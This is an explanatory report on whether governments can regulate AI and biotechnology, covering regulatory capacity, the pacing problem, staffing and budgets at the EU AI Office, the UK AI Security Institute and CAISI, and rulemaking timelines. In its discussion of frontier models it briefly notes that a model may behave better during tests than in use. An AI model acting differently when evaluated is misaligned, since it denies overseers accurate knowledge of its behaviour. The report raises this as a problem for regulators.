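# Government capacity to regulate AI and biotechnology: expertise, speed and jurisdiction

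## What a regulator needs in order to control a technology

Governments control risky technologies, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, mainly by writing rules and having an agency enforce them. Whether this works depends on the rules themselves and on regulatory capacity, which is a government's ability to learn what is happening, make suitable rules, check that people follow them and enforce them. Artificial intelligence and biotechnology both strain that capacity because the work changes quickly and much of it happens in places that inspectors have no reason to visit.

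Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, attribute regulatory capacity to money, technical skill, staff numbers, and the means to obtain and use information. They point out that regulators with similar legal powers have performed rather differently. They also distinguish four abilities that an agency may have in unequal measure: diagnosing and forecasting (analytical capacity), running the regulatory process (delivery capacity), monitoring and enforcing (oversight capacity), and bringing scattered agencies and outside parties into one decision (coordination capacity). An agency with excellent scientists but no inspectors, for example, has analytical capacity but little oversight capacity.

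In *State Capacity as Power*, Lindvall and Teorell (2016) propose measuring a state's overall capacity by the strength of the causal link between the policies its government adopts and the outcomes it intends. By this measure, a strict law that changes nobody's behaviour is a sign of weak state capacity.

### The regulator's cycle

Regulating an activity takes five steps, and a failure at one of them usually spoils the steps that come after.

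1. Notice the activity. Someone in government has to know that it is going on, and who is doing it.
2. Understand it well enough to judge what could go wrong, how easily and how badly.
3. Make a rule that covers it. The wording has to catch the risky thing without catching everything near it, and the government needs legal authority over the people concerned.
4. Check compliance, by inspection, testing or the study of records.
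5. Act on breaches, with anything from a warning letter to a recall or a prosecution.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing tools against it, applying those tools, assessing whether they worked and modifying them. The last two make enforcement a cycle, because what an agency learns from one round of breaches should change what it looks for in the next.

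The approval of a new drug in the United States shows the cycle under favourable conditions. A company first tests its compound in animals, then sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the human trials it proposes. Phase 1 trials look for basic toxicity, typically in healthy people; Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials examine safety and efficacy in patients. If the results are good, the company files a new drug application, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to review it. A review team then examines all the data and decides whether to approve the drug, as FDA's *Step 4* explains. All of these steps come before the company can sell the drug, according to FDA's *Drug Approval Process*.

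In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call such a regime "approval regulation", meaning that it combines mandatory testing with a government veto. They list the conditions that make it workable, several of which developed alongside the FDA. The agency hardly has to search for new drugs, because companies must come forward to profit from them, and patents and insurers' lists of covered medicines make drugs difficult to conceal. It can also draw on decades of research. Toxicologists know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and they can measure the damage. The rules apply to a molecule, which is the same in every pharmacy. The agency can check compliance because it has the trials on record and the number of firms, though large, is manageable. If a company breaks the rules, the agency can refuse the approval on which the whole investment depends.

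The power to refuse approval affects how companies behave long before an agency uses it. Drug companies profit more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a prosperous firm has reason to behave well toward the agency that will review its next drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds no similar motive in AI, where rich firms budget for fines every year.

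Because a drug needs FDA approval before it can be sold, a slow review keeps it off the market, which hurts the company and any patients the drug would have helped. But when a product can be sold without permission, a slow agency leaves the public using something that nobody has reviewed. Even the FDA seems to have less control over companies after it approves their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

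### Four groups that fit the model badly

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

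Any agency can notice the large AI companies that train frontier models and build products on them, but agencies first fail at understanding the technology. Carpenter and Ezell find no clear metrics for the risk of a general-purpose system. Testers can deliberately attack a model to expose its flaws (red-teaming), but they tend to look for harms they have already imagined, much as financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training may also lead an advanced model to behave better during tests than in use. The company knows the most about the model but has reasons to share little.

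American law does not formally require these companies to wait for permission either, but it is less clear whether they have to in practice. An executive order of June 2026 set up a largely voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any new licensing requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. After the White House used export controls to restrict models from the AI company Anthropic, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that the government might have created an "FDA for AI" without saying so. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, called the administration's steps de facto licensing. The government had found a way to stop a product before it had an agreed test for when to do so. Cato's main complaint was that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would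 make them safe enough.

Startups usually build on a larger company's model, often after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. The first difficulty is then writing the rule, because its drafters must decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and whether the startup must test it or the original developer, who has better access to the model's workings. Drug regulators seldom face this problem so acutely, because pharmacies do not normally alter a drug's molecule.

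Open repositories are websites where people post models, code or data for others to download. An agency can see what is posted, and a rule can apply to the person who posts it. Checking compliance is the first thing to fail, because no agency can watch what each user changes once a model's weights are on thousands of private machines. Carpenter and Ezell note that those who deploy such models are also likely to lack the organisational structures, such as a compliance department, that regulators normally use to see what a firm is doing.

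Private and informal biology laboratories include self-funded companies, shared community workshops and hobbyists at home. They may work with synthetic DNA, which suppliers make to a customer's specified sequence, so an experimenter can obtain a gene without handling the organism it came from. The first thing a regulator fails to do is notice this work, because a laboratory that sells nothing and takes no government grant may have little occasion to tell any agency what it does. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty noticing people who, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, grow their own cannabis to improve their health.

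### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two ideas dominate the literature on why governments struggle with new technology, and writers often run them together.

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, using examples that included robotics and biotechnology. In *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg applies the idea to the EU AI Act, whose first draft, in 2021, did not define general-purpose AI.

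Regulation lags behind technology both because technology moves fast and because lawmaking is slow. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) calls the slowing of US rulemaking "ossification". Over the decades, Congress, presidents and courts have burdened rulemaking with cost-benefit studies, environmental assessments, internal reviews and the near certainty of a lawsuit. Agency lawyers therefore write rules as much to withstand imagined lawsuits as to address the problem at hand, and some agencies avoid formal rules altogether. In biotechnology, Dickinson writes, agencies have had to apply outdated statutes or improvise with guidance documents.

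Such guidance is a form of soft law, which consists of codes, standards and guidelines that a state cannot directly enforce. Soft law is quicker to write and change than hard law, which consists of enforceable rules such as statutes and formal regulations. An essay on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front treats the pacing problem as a main reason for the shift towards soft law. Dickinson is more critical of the shift, because officials who govern by informal documents are harder for the public to hold to account.

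David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because the technology becomes entrenched. Firms have invested in it, workers have trained to use it, and users have arranged their habits around it, so all of them have reasons to resist.

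The Collingridge dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, though the Technology Liberation Front essay calls it a restatement of that problem with more stress on its social causes. If a legislature could pass any law overnight, the pacing problem would vanish but the dilemma would remain. Legislators still would not know in the early years what to forbid, and in the later years they would still have to overrule everyone who had come to depend on the technology. In the regulator's cycle, slow procedure hampers the making of rules, while the dilemma first hampers understanding and later hampers the government's attempts to act.

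The remedies also differ, because faster rulemaking helps with pacing but can make the dilemma worse if officials use the speed to fix rules before they know what the harms are. The same essay reads Collingridge as implicitly arguing for controlling technologies pre-emptively while they are young. Genus and Stirling instead read the book as advice to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions that people can later correct, and favour many small units over a few large ones that are expensive to abandon. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly recommends that governments, by default, continually review and update their rules for emerging technologies, with separate planning for extreme risks.

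Neither idea makes control hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation in industrial democracies and finds a good deal of success. Governments often knew how a new technology could cause harm, because a new kind of factory still emits known pollutants. Regulation lagged and then caught up. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The article also counts nuclear power, Collingridge's clearest case of the dilemma, as a success, partly because a small number of technically competent organisations run the plants.

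The article qualifies this optimism, because catching up late is good enough only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage happens first. It also puts diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest cases, and general-purpose AI fits that description fairly well. It places risks that arise from scientific research itself among the better managed, which is somewhat reassuring about biology in universities but less so about biology done at home.

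### Whether law needs to keep up

Some legal scholars reject the claim that law lags behind technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, writes that people who complain that law has failed to keep up seldom say what keeping up would mean. Existing law can already cover new technology. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and the latest model of car is subject to the ordinary rules of the road. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, accepts that technological change often raises legal problems but notes that not every technology does so.

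On this view, law needs to adapt only in particular circumstances, such as when it is unclear whether an old rule covers new conduct, or when a technology removes the reason for a rule or makes it apply too broadly or too narrowly. Courts settle many of these questions without a new statute, because judges must decide the cases before them. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was like posting a letter or making a telephone call, and it chose the telephone call. Legislatures can settle others with a small amendment, as Australia's did in 1984 when it added computer programs to the literary works that copyright protects.

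Dickinson goes further and defends delay as a deliberate policy. Legislators who act early have to guess where a technology is going, and their guesses may lock in immature designs or favour the large firms best placed to influence the drafting. Dickinson's example is the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote in 1986 to target people who broke into government and financial computers, and extended in 1996 to almost any machine on the internet. Once office workers had such machines, prosecutors and employers could plausibly read the statute as forbidding someone to check personal email in breach of company policy. The Supreme Court narrowed that reading only in 2021. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as fraud and injury liability, and let judges decide how it applies case by case.

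This argument is persuasive for harms with an identifiable victim and culprit and enough time for a lawsuit, as when a chatbot defames someone or a swindler uses a faked voice. It is much less persuasive for an engineered pathogen that has already spread, because a judgment years later repairs very little. General law also spares a government only one of the five steps, making a new rule. Judges can extend fraud law to a tool that did not exist when the law developed, but somebody still has to notice the fraud, work out how the tool produced it and find the person who used it.

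## Staff, pay and budgets in the agencies

Three public bodies lead the official examination of frontier models in Europe and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute has the most experts of the three. It tests advanced models and advises the British government, but has no power to regulate or compel anyone. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In August 2026 it gained powers that include demanding documents, evaluating models and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

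The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that also has new duties on synthetic DNA. Neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

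### Counting the staff

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary, mainly because they count different groups of people. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 were implementing the AI Act. The total had passed 125 by autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In a 2026 answer to the Parliament, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission put it above 140. The office therefore apparently took about two years to reach the size planned for its opening.

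About half of these people enforce the Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 staff in the two units that do so, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began. The Commission had earlier told the Parliament that its AI safety unit, which seems to be the same team, had more than 40.

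The EU's AI Office plans to add more posts. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 more people. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported 38 more posts, probably the same ones as the roughly 40 that Politis expects to open during 2027.

Campaigners want a larger office and most often cite a target of 160 staff by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, attributes the request to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph gives the same target, but only for staff who supervise general-purpose models. It is therefore best compared with the 71 people in the two enforcement units, or the 36 in the evaluation unit, rather than the whole office. Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules by 2025. The Czech article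 predicts that an evaluation team of 36 will act on complaints rather than check companies systematically, which is plausible for a team that size covering 27 countries.

The UK AI Security Institute reported about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. In 2026, Transformer reported that the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI therefore probably has fewer than 85 people, unless the UK institute grew a lot after August 2025.

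Budgets differ even more. The British institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's ratio is nearly one-sixth. The ratios differ mainly because ABC News leaves out the loan, and both imply that Britain spends somewhere between $80 million and $90 million a year.

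| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models | Tests advanced models, with no regulatory powers | Tests models by agreement |
| Staff | Over 140 in 2026, about 40 of them in the safety unit | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | Less than a third of the UK total |
| Money | €46.5 million, against the UK's initial £100 million | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus the loan |
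| Pay | $55,000–$120,000 in 2025 postings, lightly taxed, per Transformer | Above usual civil service rates | About $195,000 at the top of the general federal scale, per Institute for Progress |
| Hiring | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts | Federal hiring rules, with some special authorities |

### What CAISI would need

The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration asked of it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running the tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million or so would pay for managers, support staff, computing, contractors and overheads. A smaller version, with basic tests and few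 dealings with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million.

The estimate assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, a $195,200 salary plus overheads. If the four main items are nearly all staff costs, they would pay for about 150 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67–155 million. It also asks for $155–275 million to set the centre up, partly because some tests require the government to hold a copy of a model's weights. A foreign state might try to steal the weights, so the memo recommends a highly secure computing facility cut off from outside networks.

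Both estimates come from organisations that want a bigger CAISI, and both are imprecise because the agency's duties are still unsettled. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs about $100 million but has conceded that nobody can yet know the right sum. But even the smaller version would cost far more than CAISI now gets.

Congress and the White House have moved partway towards it. The president's 2027 budget request contains $27 million. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented bills of this kind from authorising more than $20 million.

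### Why posts stay empty

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. The AI Office's salaries are decent by university standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and a few have earned hundreds of millions of dollars. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the people CAISI needs could easily make more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

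In Brussels, the hiring rules make recruitment harder still. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that very few Europeans have the right skills. Many of those who do have moved to the United States or prefer to live in cities such as London and Paris. The Commission also faces pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this and thinks it is an unspoken political wish. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology.

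The most senior posts took longest to fill. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025. By the time enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission had chosen Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. The effects of the slow hiring seem to have lasted into enforcement. A New York Times investigation in September 2026, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act.

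In the United States, job cuts added to the usual delays. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Biden administration began a drive to recruit AI specialists after an executive order in October 2023. Many of them were still on probation, which can last up to three years and makes federal employees easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025. Brookings could not tell how many of them left, but it found that the government had advertised only 160 full-time posts explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026. These figures cover the whole federal government, where most AI specialists help agencies use the technology rather than regulate it, so they are better evidence about the general labour supply than about CAISI.

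### Why Britain hired faster

The UK AI Security Institute recruited quickly. Within three months of its founding, its staff had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies, a measure the institute tracked as one of its main performance targets. Recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies it wanted to recruit from.

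The institute had more money than Brussels, could pay above normal civil service rates, and faced few nationality limits in hiring. Its founders also exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared such bodies to "great startups within government." No single advantage explains the difference, and pay is probably not the main one, because the institute cannot match company salaries either. The AI Office has also attracted strong people on Commission salaries, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Simon Möller from Google. Hiring non-EU citizens and answering applicants within weeks would cost the Commission little money, although it would have to change its citizenship rule to hire non-EU citizens.

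Another explanation, from Uuk, is that many of the British staff can concentrate on advanced models because they are not part of a regulatory system. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities and must be able to defend its decisions in court. It needs lawyers and careful procedure as well as machine-learning researchers, so Britain's method would help it find researchers but could not make it the same kind of organisation.

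### From missing expertise to capture

An agency without its own experts has to learn about AI models from the companies that build them. The Institute for Progress describes this happening in Washington, where companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors, few officials have the expertise to brief policymakers, and the briefings that do take place tend to be "high-level and sanitized." Even without bribery or bad faith, officials in that position may accept a company's view of which risks are serious and which safeguards are affordable, and base rules on it.

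Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and David Moss reserve the term for cases in which an industry, through deliberate effort, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They call capture strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced altogether, and weak when the industry's influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it.

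The distinction between weak and strong capture affects the remedy. An understaffed AI Office that relied heavily on companies' own documents might be weakly captured, or might just be short of people. In both cases Europeans would probably be better off strengthening it than abolishing it, whereas strong capture would be an argument for starting again. A shortage of staff makes capture easier, but it is not capture in itself, because capture requires effort by the industry.

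There is plenty of opportunity for regulatory capture in AI, but little proof of it so far. Rishi Sunak, who led the push for the 2023 AI Safety Summit as British prime minister, has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. Acoba, the British committee that reviews former ministers' new jobs, agreed in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that many of his decisions in office had affected the technology and AI sectors. That shows a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Sunak made any decision to favour a company.

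People also move from frontier companies to agencies. Hiring them is the quickest way for an agency to stop depending on what the companies choose to tell it, but it also brings in staff who have friends, habits and perhaps future employers in the industry. The companies' motives for lobbying are also hard to judge. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that it doesn't fear competent testing, but it may prefer one friendly federal tester to many state regulators.

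### Expertise that goes unused

CAISI's recent history shows that hiring skilled staff does not guarantee that anyone will use their expertise. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. Transformer reports that many people credit it with having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its safety work.

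CAISI's position worsened in 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of 2 June put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of developing classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining CAISI in.

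Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role in testing, and there is a reasonable case for secrecy when a report might help attackers. But CAISI's published work had described security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and American businesses could use this information when deciding what to install.

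The clearest sign of CAISI's weak position came when its parent agency, the Commerce Department, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a decision it had made by July 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, who had taken over from Burns, reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the tests counted for little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Much of this account rests on unnamed sources, so it is uncertain how much CAISI's advice mattered.

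The United States had analytical capacity in CAISI but lacked the coordination to bring it into the decision. Britain has coordinated better without giving its institute any regulatory powers. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work, and Leung, who works there, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The difference may partly reflect what each body was free to make public.

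By November 2026 the American centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had no permanent director because Fall had resigned. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, since a centre with more influence over decisions might also be less free to report unwelcome results.

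Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a legal basis, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and supercomputers, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Neither a legal basis nor a move would oblige a president to follow the centre's advice.

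### Special pay, short-term staff and industry fees

Federal agencies can already pay some specialists more than the normal ceiling, and both American estimates rely on such exceptions for senior researchers. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Its sponsor proposed an amendment to remove the cap but then withdrew it. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends hiring government experts at close to industry pay, which would be extremely expensive for the most sought-after researchers if followed literally. Britain's experience suggests that a moderate pay premium can work when the job is interesting and the offer comes quickly.

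Secondments, in which another agency or a university lends an employee, are quicker to arrange. The Institute for Progress considers them a stopgap that could not sustain even the smaller version of CAISI. The US Tech Force is a larger temporary scheme. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, say that it should bring roughly 1,000 technical experts into government for limited terms, which Brookings gives as two years. Its purpose is to help agencies carry out AI projects, so it does not by itself supply regulators. Short terms could suit building a new test, because that work has a clear end. They suit enforcement less well, because investigators may leave before a case ends while the company's lawyers stay on.

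Agencies can also share experts. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking Ahead* that the EU and British bodies have overlapping mandates, and set out four levels of engagement between them, from collaboration to separation. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, although Christoph warns that few outsiders are qualified to assess frontier models.

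The remaining option is to make the industry pay. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, and in return the agency accepts target dates for its decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers, which made approvals considerably faster. Evidence about their effect on safety is more mixed. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. This suggests that the problem lies more with the deadlines than with the fees, but both are part of the same agreement, which the FDA renegotiates with the industry every five years. It is harder to establish whether the fees also led to weak capture, because faster approval benefits patients as well as companies.

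In 2025 the Commission proposed similar fees for part of the AI Act. Under the text circulated by the Council of the EU, providers of certain high-risk AI systems would pay for testing when they applied to the Commission for an assessment. The scheme did not cover the evaluation of frontier models, for which fees would be harder to design. A drug company pays because it cannot sell without approval, whereas a frontier developer in Europe can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to evaluate it. The Commission would therefore need to impose a compulsory levy. Because so few frontier developers would share it, the Commission would also have to ensure that the budget could withstand any one of them leaving the market.

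## How long rules take while the technology moves

Even an agency with enough experts has to wait for rules it can enforce. In the EU and the United States, a binding rule often takes one to four years to make, and companies usually get more time after that to prepare. Some of this time protects the public from careless or unlawful rules, so shortening it isn't always an improvement.

### Making a law in the EU

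An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each settle their own position, then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present. The law passes once Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. A regulation, like the AI Act, binds people in all 27 countries without further national legislation, though its duties often begin in stages.

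The treaties allow up to three readings of a proposal, but in the 2019–2024 term 86% of proposals passed at first reading and the rest at an early second reading, after 973 trilogue meetings in all (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025). Proposals adopted at first reading took 17 months on average, and those adopted at second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). These averages exclude the drafting before a proposal and the preparation period after adoption.

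Biotechnology law can take longer. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the strict 2001 rules on genetically modified organisms also cover plants made with newer gene-editing methods. Five years later, in July 2023, the Commission proposed lighter rules for some of those plants, and negotiators took another 29 months to reach a deal.

### Making a rule in the United States

An American agency can make binding rules only if Congress has passed a statute giving it the power, and passing that statute is often the slowest step. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–24 Congress. Any bill not passed by the end of a Congress lapses.

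Once a statute authorizes a rule, the agency drafts it and estimates its costs and benefits. A White House office reviews important drafts, normally for up to 90 days. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. It must answer significant comments when it issues the final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule. Anyone the rule harms can then sue. A court may strike it down because the agency exceeded its statute or reasoned badly, and judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024.

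The fixed periods add up to well under a year, but the whole process takes much longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the time goes into drafting, analysis and review inside the government rather than public comment.

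The Agriculture Department's attempt to replace its 1987 rules on genetically engineered organisms, mostly crops, took longer than that average. The department published a proposal in 2008 and withdrew it in 2015. It published another in January 2017 and withdrew it the same year. A third proposal, from June 2019, became a final rule in May 2020. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the new rule, and the department went back to the old ones.

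### The AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The dates in this table come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of the AI Act.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 19 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 31 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 37 |
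| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices begin | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products begin (originally August 2027) | 87 |

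Under the Act, high-risk systems include stand-alone software, such as programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

The EU AI Act passed at first reading but took 37 months, more than twice the average, partly because its subject changed during the negotiations. The Commission had written the proposal for systems with a specific purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI, and Parliament added its own rules for the underlying models in June 2023. Verfassungsblog reported that how to regulate the most capable models was still among the main disputes in the last weeks of talks.

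The delay had one benefit. At the average pace, the Act would have passed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, probably with much weaker rules for the models behind such chatbots. Lawmakers would then have had to reopen a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

### Procedure, preparation and politics

The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect 79 months after the Act was proposed. Lawmaking took 37 of those months, and formalities before entry into force took about two more. The Act then gave companies and governments 24 months to prepare. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, added the other 16 when it postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Legislative procedure therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the wait.

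In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blamed the postponement mainly on late technical standards and on member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules. The Commission also missed a legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026). By June only eight member states had designated the authorities that would police AI products, according to a Tech Policy Press report cited in ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

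Lawmakers still had a choice about the dates, even though preparation was missing. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council rejected that mechanism and set fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For stand-alone systems, the date is 2 December 2027, the latest the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the public will not get earlier protection even if the standards are ready sooner.

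Some politicians also wanted the delay for its own sake. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The other, Michael McNamara, said the purpose was legal certainty. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Omnibus is part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, which grew out of reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's economy.

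The Omnibus passed through the ordinary procedure in just over seven months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun. Changing dates is easier than writing a new code, but the law also changed the AI Office's powers and added a prohibition. The EU could move this fast because most governments and parties wanted a result before a fixed date.

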